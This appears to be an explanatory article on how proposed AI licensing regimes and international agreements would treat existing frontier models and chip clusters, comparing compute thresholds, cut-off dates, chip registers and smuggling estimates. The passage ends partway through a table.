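# Grandfathering existing AI models and computing clusters under new licensing regimes

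## What a licensing regime finds already in place

Grandfathering means exempting things that existed before a rule from that rule, wholly, partly or for a time. In AI regulation, these are trained models and the clusters of specialised chips that train and run them. Policymakers and researchers have proposed licensing regimes, under which a developer would need official permission to train or run the most capable models (usually called frontier models), and some have drafted international agreements that would forbid training above a certain size. No international regime of this kind is in force. Companies already sell such models, and people have already downloaded copies of others, so the drafters of any such regime have to decide what happens to existing models.

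The term "grandfathering" comes from American voting law. Around 1900, several Southern states imposed literacy or property tests on voters but excused men whose fathers or grandfathers could vote before a date in the 1860s, when hardly any Black Americans could. The Supreme Court struck down such clauses in 1915.

### How a frontier model comes about

A large language model consists of numbers called weights. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* describes them as billions or trillions of dials, which an algorithm adjusts until the system can predict text. Most of this adjustment happens in pretraining, when the model acquires its general knowledge from a very large and varied body of data. The developer then post-trains the model, either on narrower data or through reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and the algorithm reinforces those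 that score well. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, such enhancements require far less computation than pretraining.

Running a trained model to produce outputs is called inference. A single request takes very little computation compared with a training run, but a popular model serves hundreds of millions of people, and over its lifetime inference can use several orders of magnitude more computation than training did. Inference doesn't change the weights, so a model can be used for as long as someone has a copy and the chips to run it. A ban on new training runs therefore does not, by itself, stop the use of existing models.

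American laboratories generally keep the weights of their best models on private servers and sell access through an app or a programming interface. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, and anyone with enough hardware can then run their own copy privately or train it further.

### Why regulators count operations

A licence needs a test for which models it covers, ideally one that a regulator can apply before anyone knows what the finished model can do. Existing laws and most proposals use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations a computer performs to train the model, counted in FLOP. *The role of compute thresholds* likens this total to the distance a car has travelled. It differs from the speed of a chip, which is measured in FLOP per second, and the difference matters throughout this subject.

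The case for counting FLOP rests on scaling laws, the observed pattern that a model's prediction errors fall as developers train it with more compute, data and parameters. The model's practical abilities improve less smoothly, with occasional jumps. Still, a developer can estimate the FLOP count before training starts, and an inspector can check it afterwards. Only runs costing millions of dollars reach the high thresholds, so universities and small firms fall below them. The same article acknowledges the measure's weaknesses and treats a threshold as a filter that should trigger closer scrutiny. Better algorithms keep lowering the compute that a given ability requires. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing inference, points out that the European and American thresholds ignore inference, although a model trained with 10^24 FLOP may match one trained with 10^26 if it reasons longer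 or samples many answers.

The EU and the United States have both attached requirements to training-compute thresholds, but neither required a licence. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, and gives its provider extra duties. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report models above 10^26 FLOP, until President Trump revoked it. OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023. But according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frameworks up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, the most demanding American state bills failed, and those that became law mainly require developers to write and publish safety frameworks.

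A tiered licensing regime sets several thresholds, each with its own duties. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which surveys eight proposals for international AI agreements, separates "regulated" thresholds, above which an activity needs a licence or monitoring, from "strict" ones, above which it is prohibited. Only four of the eight proposals give numbers for these thresholds, and their strict thresholds for training range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The lowest is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Under it, developers may train freely up to 10^22 FLOP, need approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24, and may not exceed a compute cap of 10^24.

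Caps can also apply to hardware. The same draft forbids keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility (an H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, about 10^15 FLOP per second at its peak). The two limits belong together because the amount of hardware determines how quickly a training run can reach a given amount of compute. Sixteen H100s at 40 percent of peak would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. The largest data centre listed in *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. At the same 40 percent, and if the whole site could work on a single run, it would pass 10^24 FLOP in about half an hour and 10^27 in just under three weeks.

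### Announcement, cut-off and entry into force

Discussions of grandfathering often confuse three dates. The announcement date is when developers learn that a rule is coming. The cut-off date determines whether a model or cluster counts as existing, and so whether it is old enough for an exemption. The date of entry into force is when the law takes effect.

In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the cut-off for existing models is the date the agreement enters into force. Any later training of an AI created before that date counts as post-training and falls under a separate, lower limit. The EU's AI Act uses two dates. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its copyright and training-data duties for general-purpose models, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports, apply to models placed on the market from 2 August 2025. A model released in the year between still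 counted as an existing model. Rules can also be announced well before they become law. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, a safety law for powerful models, in June 2025, and the governor signed it only in December.

Developers can use the gap between announcement and cut-off to add to the stock of existing models. Drafters can close the gap by backdating the cut-off to the announcement, but then the rule applies to training runs that were lawful, and perhaps half paid for, when they started.

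A rule with a cutoff date must also specify which event has to happen before that date. The European test is whether a model has been placed on the market. The draft agreement refers to an AI "created" before the date, which could mean the end of pretraining or something later. Epoch AI's 2025 list of large models includes Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, then still in training, with a preliminary estimate of 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Such a model would not yet count as existing under a market test, but lawyers could argue either way under a creation test.

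### Four treatments

A regime can deal with an existing model in four basic ways, and each has a rough counterpart for chips.

| Treatment | Existing model | Existing chips |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption | The holder goes on running, selling and training it as before | The cluster stays in use outside the new rules |
| Retroactive licence | The holder must meet the new rules, usually by a deadline, to keep it in use | The owner must declare the cluster and accept monitoring, or fit verification devices |
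| Deployment-only permit | The holder may run it but not train it further | The cluster may do inference but no training |
| Withdrawal | The holder must stop offering it and may have to delete the weights | The owner must shut the cluster down, dismantle it or destroy it |

Only the first option fully grandfathers an existing model. A deployment-only permit does so partially, because the model can stay in use but can't be trained further. A retroactive licence with a distant deadline grandfathers the model until that deadline, and withdrawal doesn't grandfather it at all.

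Drafters can combine options from different rows of the table. Scher and colleagues would let existing models stay in use and allow some further training, up to 10^23 FLOP per run, a treatment between an exemption and a deployment-only permit. Existing chips could also stay in use, but any cluster above the 16-chip limit would have to be in a monitored facility, which is closer to a retroactive licence.

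The parallel between the two columns has a limit. The same draft cites the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of capital ships, as precedent for a ceiling below what states already possess. A chip, like a ship, is in one place and can be physically destroyed, but model weights are a file that can be copied. If only the developer holds a model, a regulator at least knows whom to address. An open-weight model may have thousands of holders, most of them unknown, and a licence or an order to delete would reach only those who come forward.

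### How many models there are

The best public counts come from Epoch AI and are about a year and a half old. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (Epoch AI, 2025) reports at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI's list for the higher thresholds dates from mid-2025. The table compares these counts with two forecasts, one from the same report and one from *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI.

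| Training compute above | Known models, mid-2025 | Forecast made in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | at least 324 | |
| 10^24 FLOP | between the figures above and below | |
| 10^25 FLOP | 33, and possibly 22 more | 103 to 306 by the end of 2028 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | about 30 by the start of 2027 (range 10 to 80) |
| 10^27 FLOP | none | |

The two models above 10^26 FLOP were xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at roughly 1.5 × 10^26. Epoch AI has since named Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26, as the largest known training run, but that statement is undated and probably no longer current. Epoch AI's dashboard, updated in November 2026, still shows the training compute of frontier language models growing fivefold a year. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so a year of growth at that rate gives about 2.5 × 10^27. If that trend has held, models above 10^27 FLOP should exist by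 now, even if no public count includes them.

A licensing authority could not simply adopt such a list, because many developers no longer disclose their training compute and Epoch AI has to infer it from hardware, cost or test scores. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which republishes the figures, says that an estimate labelled "confident" may be off by a factor of three in either direction, a "likely" one by a factor of ten, and a "speculative" one by a factor of about thirty. Epoch AI puts the probable range for Claude Opus 4 at 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, which straddles the former US reporting threshold. Inflection-2.5 is listed at exactly 10^25 only because Epoch AI assumed that its developer had used at least as much compute as for the previous version. The calculation from the developer's own statement came to 8.4 × 10^24, just under the European threshold.

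The counts also depend on how a model is defined. Epoch AI counts distinct large training runs, so it treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek made by post-training V3, as one model. A regime that licensed every deployed variant would need a much longer register. The counts omit models that companies have trained but never announced.

Open-weight models make up a large share of the total, but a smaller share of the models trained with the most compute. When Epoch AI surveyed the 81 models it knew above 10^23 FLOP in 2024, almost half had downloadable weights, and most of those were between 10^23 and 10^24. Scher and colleagues put two open-weight models above their proposed cap, DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24. The 2025 list of 33 models above 10^25 does not mark open weights, but anyone can download at least four of them: Llama 3.1-405B,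 Nemotron-4 340B, Mistral Large 2 and Grok-2. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, which has 2.7 trillion parameters. Fortune (2026) reported that it was the largest open-weight language model then available. Training compute can't be calculated from the parameter count alone, so a regulator would need Moonshot's records or an estimate to place Kimi K3 in a tier under a FLOP-based licence.

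The hardware is in place too, with some 16 million H100-equivalents sold by the third quarter of 2025 on Epoch AI's estimate.

The 33 models on the list belong to a dozen organisations, most of them American or Chinese, and an international regime would need the consent of their governments. An exemption makes that consent easier to get because nobody has to give up a model they have already paid for, but it also leaves the world's most capable systems outside the regime.

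## What the published international proposals say about existing models

Most proposals for an international AI regime restrict training, so they do not affect finished models. Some also restrict running a model, which would take existing models out of use unless the proposal exempted them. Few proposals address existing models directly, so whether they are covered usually depends on whether the text regulates training, development, deployment or operation.

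### Old models stay in use, with a limit on further training

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025, has the most explicit rule on existing models. It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires monitoring of those between 10^22 and 10^24. No article bans running an existing model, and the commentary lists "running old models" among the activities a monitored data centre may continue. Post-training of old models is limited to 10^23 FLOP per run, a tenth of the limit for training a new model.

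Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Developers had published the weights of many of them, so "it is not feasible to prevent people from using them". Scher and colleagues think governments can prevent large modifications to these models, because such modifications take many chips and a lot of time, and the draft brings large clusters under inspection.

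This argument covers only open-weight models, because a government could order a company to switch off a model that exists only on the company's own servers. The draft's reason for exempting those models is that people get legitimate use out of services like ChatGPT, which the authors wanted to preserve while stopping further advances. They describe this as an attempt to balance costs and benefits, and concede that the balance may not be optimal.

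The holder of an existing model could do further training below 10^22 FLOP without permission. For further training between 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP, the holder would have to submit the training code and a FLOP estimate in advance, give inspectors access to the data, use only techniques from an approved list, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Further training above 10^23 FLOP would be banned, although the agreement's technical body could authorise exceptions for purposes such as medicine, self-driving vehicles and safety testing.

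The limit is proportionally tighter for models trained with more compute. One permitted run could add 2.5 percent to the original compute of DeepSeek-R1, which was about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, but less than a tenth of one percent to that of Claude Opus 4, which was roughly 1.5 × 10^26. The limit applies to each run, and the draft's definitions contain no rule for adding successive runs together.

The chip rules do more to enforce the limit on new models than the limit on existing ones. Scher and colleagues calculate that an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s, using 8-bit arithmetic at 50 percent utilisation, would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, which they consider impractical enough to deter people. The same cluster would reach 10^23 FLOP in about ten weeks, so someone with half a million dollars' worth of unmonitored chips could break the post-training limit on a downloaded model in that time.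 Inspectors would need a tip-off or other intelligence to find out.

The vagueness of "created" hardly matters for a frontier run still in progress at the cut-off, because the developer has to stop either way. If the half-trained model counts as existing, the developer may add only 10^23 FLOP in a run, and if it doesn't, the whole run falls under the 10^24 FLOP cap.

Two provisions could still take an old model out of use. Article I forbids parties to deploy artificial superintelligence as well as develop it, and the definition (an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity) applies regardless of when the AI was built. Article VII requires owners to power off any AI hardware whose use inspectors can't verify, which would also stop any model running on it.

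The exemption also depends on a judgement about what existing models can do. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, existing AIs did not obviously seem capable enough for their use to speed up the creation of superintelligence substantially. They wrote that the exemption would fail if a model already existed that could cause a catastrophe just by running, or that could automate much of AI development, because governments would then have to control inference as well as training. The draft concentrates on training, and they expect controls on inference to be more invasive. Developers have released several generations of models since August 2025, so governments adopting the draft today would have to reassess what existing models can do before copying the exemption.

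MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, gives the same three figures for the limits. It also outlines a path to adoption in which the United States and China would first commit not to use AI for purposes such as attacks on critical infrastructure, then notify each other of major training runs, and only later negotiate binding limits. The cut-off date is the day the agreement enters into force, so every model finished during these stages would count as existing.

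The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has a variant of MIRI's proposal. Its Article IV sets the same limits, but a training run is automatically approved if the supervising agency neither answers within 30 days nor asks for more time. A company that wanted to train an old model further with 5 × 10^22 FLOP could therefore proceed under the book's version if the agency did not respond, but would need the consent of both governments' inspectors under MIRI's.

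### A cap on whatever a model produces

*Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre's 2025 proposal for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI, has no exemption for existing models. Chapter 8 would have governments cap the total compute behind anything a model produces, initially at 10^27 FLOP, and the speed at which a model runs, initially at 10^20 FLOP per second. The cap on total compute would apply every time someone uses a model, regardless of when its developer trained it.

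Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* combine these caps with five risk tiers based on three properties: autonomy (the system can carry out many-step tasks with little human oversight), generality (it can do many kinds of task, including ones nobody trained it for) and intelligence (it matches human experts at what it does best). Several tiers require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk stays below an agreed level.

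| Tier | Which systems | Requirement for training | Requirement for deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | None | None |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | None | Depends on risk and use, possibly a safety case |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with the national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Advance approval of a safety and security plan | Stricter safety case, plus features such as a kill switch that nobody can remove |
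| RT-4 | Above 10^27 FLOP in training or 10^20 FLOP per second in inference | Ban until an international agreement lifts the cap | The same ban |

The appendix treats GPT-4 as general but not strongly autonomous or intelligent, which puts it in RT-1. A later model that matches experts and works through long tasks unsupervised would be in RT-3. If such a model already exists, its developer can no longer get approval before training it, and the text has no transitional rule. The deployment requirement would still apply, but an open-weight model could not meet it because nobody can add a permanent kill switch to copies that other people have already downloaded. Aguirre addresses this case only in a note to Keep the Future Human, where he writes that open-weight models should get no exemption from the safety criteria and that regulators should assume users will strip out any safeguards they can.

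#### A model already above 10^27 FLOP

When Aguirre proposed the cap, it was "larger than any currently trained AI system", according to the note, so no existing model needed an exemption. If Epoch AI's growth trend has held, some models now exceed it.

Such a model would stay in use at first. The example timetable in Keep the Future Human begins with an American order to halt "any new AI training runs" that might pass the limit, wording that does not cover finished models. Within about a year, companies would have to register training runs above 10^25 FLOP. The caps would become legally binding later, once the countries that make advanced chips, and any others that join, had agreed on them. From then on, every output of the model would break the limit.

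The operator of a model whose training compute exceeds the cap could do little to make it comply. Running the model more slowly would not reduce its training compute, and distilling it into a smaller model would not help because Aguirre's counting rules add the larger model's compute to the smaller one's. The operator could keep the weights, since the proposal does not require anyone to delete them, and wait for governments to raise the cap. The tier table allows for this, and Aguirre calls the figure adjustable. A government that adopted the proposal today would have to either raise the cap or have some of the best models in use withdrawn.

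#### A model below 10^27 FLOP that runs too fast

A model trained with less than 10^27 FLOP can still end up in RT-4 if its operator runs it at more than 10^20 FLOP per second, which is about 100,000 H100s at peak speed. The largest data centre on Epoch AI's list has fifteen times that capacity. The operator can easily return the model to the tier that its abilities call for by using fewer chips.

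Whether a popular chatbot exceeds the speed limit depends on what counts as one system. Keep the Future Human applies the limit to an AI system "of connected neural networks and other software". Under that wording, thousands of copies answering separate users would presumably count as separate systems, each far below the limit, while the same copies working together on one project would count as one system. But the appendix also allows the speed of the whole cluster as an approximation, and a regulator who used it would count all the copies in a data centre together.

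The training cap would also restrict the use of a model just under it, because the cap counts the compute used to produce an output as well as the compute used in training. A model trained with 9.9 × 10^26 FLOP would have 10^25 FLOP left for each output. A system running continuously at the full permitted speed would use that up in about 28 hours.

Aguirre's Keep the Future Human would apply its liability rules to existing models too. Creating or operating a system that is strong in all three properties would carry strict liability, so those responsible would pay for harm even if nobody proved fault. The rule covers hosts as well as developers, so a cloud company that offered an old open-weight model of this kind would share the liability. Operators could avoid it by showing, among other things, that the system stays at least ten times below both caps. For an existing model, that means less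 than 10^26 FLOP of training compute, which nearly every model on Epoch AI's 2025 list would satisfy.

### Licences backed by a power to delete

ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, proposes to turn national AI safety institutes into regulators. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* describes three licences:

- A training licence, for developers who aim to train a model above 10^25 FLOP.
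- A compute licence, for cloud providers and data centres operating above 10^17 FLOP per second, roughly 100 H100s.
- An application licence, for developers who want to build on a licensed model. Approval is automatic if the application adds no significant capability.

The proposal has no provision for models that already exist when the regulator opens. Read literally, the training licence covers only developers who still have training to do. The compute licence covers existing data centres because it applies to anyone operating one. The application licence is harder to interpret because it presupposes a licensed model, and a model that predates the regulator has no licence. Either new applications of these older models need no permission, or nobody can get permission for them. Drafters would have to choose, since a large share of the software industry's AI products now rely on models that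 would predate the regulator.

ControlAI's proposed prohibitions matter more for existing models than its licences do. They would apply even to models below the compute thresholds, and they are not limited to new models. One would bar developing or deploying any AI system without a safety case showing that it will not use dangerous capabilities. A developer whose existing model lacked a safety case would have to withdraw the model until it produced one, which would amount to retroactive licensing with no transition period. Another would ban AI systems that improve or develop other AI systems, so laboratories could not use their existing models for that work.

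If developers break a prohibition, the regulator may revoke their licences, prosecute them and "delete their AI systems". A safety board could also order the shutdown of models and applications. These are the strongest powers over existing models in the proposals discussed here. They could work against a company that keeps its weights private, but not against downloaded copies of published weights.

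ControlAI also has a larger plan, *A Narrow Path* (2024), which aims to prevent superintelligence for twenty years through national rules and new international institutions. *Keep the Future Human* describes it as more centralised than Aguirre's own proposal, with all frontier development in a single international body and outright prohibitions instead of graduated ones. Moving development into one body would not by itself settle who may keep using existing models.

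### Rules about development only

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews earlier proposals and recommends its own, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Under the treaty, national AI safety institutes would set the compute threshold "above which development should be regulated". The institutes would also audit models during development, and if they found an unacceptable risk, governments would have to pause the development.

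The recommendations contain no rule on existing models. They require audits "for models above the threshold", which an auditor could read as including finished models, but the only listed consequence of a bad result is a pause in development. A pause has no effect on a finished model, so an institute could establish that a model on sale is dangerous and have no power under the treaty to withdraw it. The audits of security and risk management would work better, because they apply to the company, and the weights of an old model above the threshold can still be stolen.

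The older proposals in the review differ mainly in their thresholds. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil's 2023 draft Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence set a threshold of 10^21 FLOP, the lowest that Scholefield and colleagues report. By 2025, at least 324 known models had used at least 100 times that much compute. Such a low cap could conceivably apply to new training, but if it also covered models in use, hundreds of them would exceed it on the first day. A treaty of this kind therefore needs to explicitly exempt existing models or apply only to future training.

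Tolga Bilge's treaty proposal would reserve AI development above 10^23 FLOP for a joint international laboratory and ban it for everyone above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Companies already hold models above both thresholds. As the review describes it, the proposal restricts development, so it is unclear whether companies could keep these models or would have to hand them over to the laboratory. Robert Trager and colleagues propose that certified states restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. A trade restriction can affect existing models because it applies to products on sale, regardless of when the models were trained.

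Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose what they call a Compute Pause Button, a set of controls on chips that would let governments stop large training runs. They describe its purpose as preventing dangerous models from coming into being, and the mechanisms they list contain no exemption or prohibition for models that developers have already trained. Some of the mechanisms would nevertheless affect such models in different ways:

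- **Model locking.** The chip encrypts the weights during training, so that nobody can run the model elsewhere without a key from an oversight body. This works only for models trained on chips with the feature. The weights of existing models are already unencrypted.
- **Compute receipts.** Secure processors would record how much computation went into a model, back to its random starting values. An existing model has no receipts, so a regulator would have to accept an estimate for everything that happened before.
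- **Offline licensing.** Each chip gets a budget of FLOP and stops or slows down when it has used the budget up, until an authority grants more. As described, the budget covers computation in general. An authority that refused to renew it would stop old models on that chip along with new training.

Al Ramiah and colleagues expect that, after about a year of research, manufacturers could add offline licensing to existing chips through a firmware update, although a well-funded opponent might tamper with it. The Pause Button therefore covers existing chips much better than existing models, which it affects only through the chips.

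### A promise to exempt open models

The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, worked on national legislation rather than a treaty. In an online discussion of an early draft, one of the drafters wrote that the group would exempt existing open-source models. The drafter agreed with critics that nobody could recall these models, and wanted to prevent the release of more capable ones. These were personal remarks, not the text of a bill. The group's *Model Legislation* (2025) would require permits based on independent private audits, as well as hardware monitoring, and would give the government emergency powers.

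The reasoning is the same as MIRI's, but the exemption is narrower. MIRI's draft lets everyone keep running old models, while the drafter promised this only for published ones. This narrower exemption gives developers a reason to publish weights before the cut-off date, because publication would exempt a model that might otherwise need a permit. Aguirre removes that incentive by refusing to exempt open-weight models, but regulators could hardly enforce the resulting rule against private users, though they could enforce it against companies and hosting services.

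### Models that a later, lower threshold would catch

Several proposals provide for lowering thresholds over time to keep up with better algorithms, so existing models would remain a problem after a regime begins. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. They would let the head of the technical body change thresholds immediately in an emergency, for up to thirty days. Miotti and Wasil would have the parties review their thresholds at least once a year. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, whom Scholefield and colleagues cite, suggest revisions as often as every couple of months.

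Each time the limit is lowered, some models that were lawful the day before will exceed it. Under MIRI's draft, these models stay in use because the threshold applies to training runs, and the post-training limit already covers further training of any finished model. Under Aguirre's cap, they would have to be withdrawn. If his international agency lowered the limit from 10^27 to 3 × 10^26 FLOP, a model like Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26, would have to go out of service even though its developer had complied with every earlier rule. Keep the Future Human gives the agency the power to lower the limit but includes no transition period for the affected models. The agency would probably hesitate to use this power, since each use would shut down products that people rely on.

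### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Existing models | Existing chips | Further training of existing models | Cut-off date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Stay in use | Stay in use, in monitored facilities if the cluster exceeds 16 H100-equivalents | Up to 10^23 FLOP per run, with approval above 10^22 | Entry into force |
| Keep the Future Human | Ban above 10^27 FLOP or 10^20 FLOP per second; tiered requirements below | Firmware updates, and remote permission for clusters above 10^18 FLOP per second | Counts towards the 10^27 FLOP total | None |
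| ControlAI | No specific rule, but the prohibitions and the power to delete apply | Licence for data centres above 10^17 FLOP per second | Application licence for licensed models; no rule for others | None |
| Scholefield and colleagues | No specific rule; power only to pause development | Reporting by cloud providers, possibly retrofits | Oversight if it counts as development above the threshold | None |
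| Al Ramiah and colleagues | No specific rule | Firmware licences and retrofits | Only within the FLOP budget of the chips | None |
| Center for AI Policy | A drafter's promise to exempt open-source models | Hardware monitoring | No specific promise | None given with the promise |

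## Declaring existing chips, clusters and weights

A government needs an inventory of existing chips, clusters and weights before it can exempt, license or destroy them. If a regime exempts old clusters, inspectors need a list of those that existed on the cut-off date, or an owner could pass off a cluster built later as an old one. If the regime orders clusters dismantled, inspectors need to know how many to look for.

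The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. It tests whether a state's first inventory is correct, meaning that everything on it exists as described, and complete, meaning that nothing is missing. Inspectors can test correctness by visiting the sites on the list. Completeness is much harder to test because inspectors have to search places that aren't on the list.

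### The chip register in MIRI's draft

Article V of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues gives each government 120 days after the agreement enters into force to find every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents in its territory, bring it into a declared facility, and send a register to the agreement's technical body. A large data centre can stay where it is, under its present owner. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely.

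For each cluster, the register lists the location, the type and number of chips, any serial numbers, and the connections between the chips, which determine whether they can work together on one training run. The version of the treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between machines exceed 25 gigabits per second, or if they share a workload. Only clusters with more than 16 H100s would have to be declared, so three standard eight-H100 servers in the same building would count but two would not.

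Scher and colleagues chose a threshold of 16 chips to fit their limits on training. They assume that 16 chips perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second. At that speed, the cluster would reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring begins, in 7.3 days and the prohibited 10^24 FLOP in two years. An undeclared cluster of this size could therefore easily carry out a training run that needs approval, but would struggle to complete a banned one. They say the threshold may have to come down to eight chips.

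Governments update the register at least every 90 days. They give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips, at home or abroad, and wait for the technical body to approve the move, which inspectors may watch. Broken chips count as working ones until inspectors have certified their destruction, so an owner can't claim that working chips are defective and then sell them.

Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. At that rate, it grows by about 30 percent in the 90 days between updates, so the register would be badly out of date without the draft's separate rules for tracking new chips from the factory to a declared site.

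Inspectors check the register against documents and what they find on site. Governments can require owners to report, go through distributors' sales records, and interview the technicians who build data centres. Other parties can demand an inspection of an unlisted site. Scher and colleagues expect clusters of 100,000 chips to be easy to find, and clusters of 10,000 probably easy too. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and think those below 100 may be quite difficult to find.

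They also consider a staged version, in which governments would have 10 days to declare sites with more than 100,000 chips and another 30 days to declare those with more than 10,000. Intelligence services could then keep pace more easily, but states would have more opportunity to hide the smaller sites.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Haydn Belfield of Cambridge University proposed a register of individual chips instead of clusters. Every state-of-the-art chip would have a unique number, supported by chain-of-custody records and random audits. This would make it easier to check whether the register is complete, because a chip that was manufactured but never declared would leave a number unaccounted for, while a list of clusters doesn't show when one is missing. The advantage is smaller for existing chips, because someone would first have to reconstruct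 who bought them.

### How many chips there are to declare

Public estimates suggest that the world's stock of AI chips was equivalent to about 20 million H100s at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) attributes about 5 million of these, or a quarter, to Google. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of the total, up from 63 percent in early 2024, so these five companies could supply most of a first inventory from their own records.

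The total is much larger by now. Epoch AI's page *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If the stock tripled to 20 million H100-equivalents in 2025, about 13 million were added that year, and adding 2.5 times as many in 2026 would bring the total to roughly 50 million by the end of the year. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that about 60 very large data centres have a capacity of 12 million H100-equivalents, about 27 percent of what the world has deployed. That implies a total of 44 million in July 2026, which is probably too high because the 12 million includes sites still under construction.

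The United States has received 72 percent of the computing power added since 2022 and China about 10 percent, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The figure for China includes chips made there. China's share of the number of chips is higher, at 18 percent, because Chinese companies rely more on slower chips, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news article on the same data. A register therefore has to list the type of each chip as well as the quantity.

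None of these estimates could serve as a register. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* records who owns chips but not where they are, and American companies often build data centres abroad. It counts most chips when the manufacturer books the sale, which can be months before they are switched on, and it omits unsold stock. OpenAI and Anthropic hardly appear as owners because they rent nearly all their chips. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected an error that had inflated the total by about a million H100-equivalents, most likely more than all the chips smuggled into China by then.

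A regime that registered only running data centres would miss chips in storage. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in Hong Kong, waiting for permission to enter mainland China. An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100. MIRI's definition covers any set of chips above the threshold, so China would have to declare these H200s even if they were still in their boxes.

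### Smuggled chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 (90 percent range 290,000 to 1.6 million). The central estimate is about 3 percent of the world's stock and a third of China's. An earlier estimate by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), for 2024 alone, had a median of 140,000 chips and a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

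The ranges are wide because most smuggling probably goes undetected. Epoch AI counted nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents in indictments and press investigations, and assumed that these were about a quarter of what smugglers had diverted, with a range of 10 to 80 percent. It then made a separate estimate from the number of Chinese dealers and the size of their orders, got a similar answer, and combined the two.

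For a baseline declaration, the width of the range matters more than its midpoint. Suppose China declared every legally acquired chip and 300,000 smuggled ones. American analysts could not tell whether the declaration was complete or omitted a million chips, because both possibilities fall within the range. The Chinese government might not know either. Selling these chips isn't illegal in China, but dealers have good reason to protect their suppliers abroad, who would face prosecution.

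The known cases came to light largely because two sets of records did not match:

- Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to a press investigation. Nvidia's own count at the company's sites found the equivalent of about 86,000. Nobody has proved that the missing 50,000 went to China.
- American prosecutors charged employees of the server maker Supermicro with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. Part of their case is that the official buyer had nowhere to put so many machines.
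- China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, as Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found.

Inspectors could check a register the same way, by comparing what the factories shipped with what owners declared. Location verification, which lets a regulator check remotely where a chip is, might also help. Tavenner reports in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that American policymakers are increasingly interested in using it to enforce export controls. It would be less useful for a first inventory, because owners who want to hide existing chips can decline to install the necessary firmware.

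### Why the number of undeclared chips matters more than their share

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that untracked chips matter if there are enough of them for a large training run, however small their share of the world total. A register that covers 99 percent of the world's chips could therefore still leave out too many. The table below shows how long hidden clusters of different sizes would need for a training run, using MIRI's assumptions about speed and a world stock of 20 million chips. The last column uses Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as an example of a frontier model from 2025.

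| Undeclared H100-equivalents in one cluster | Share of world stock | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.00008% | 2 years | about 1,000 years |
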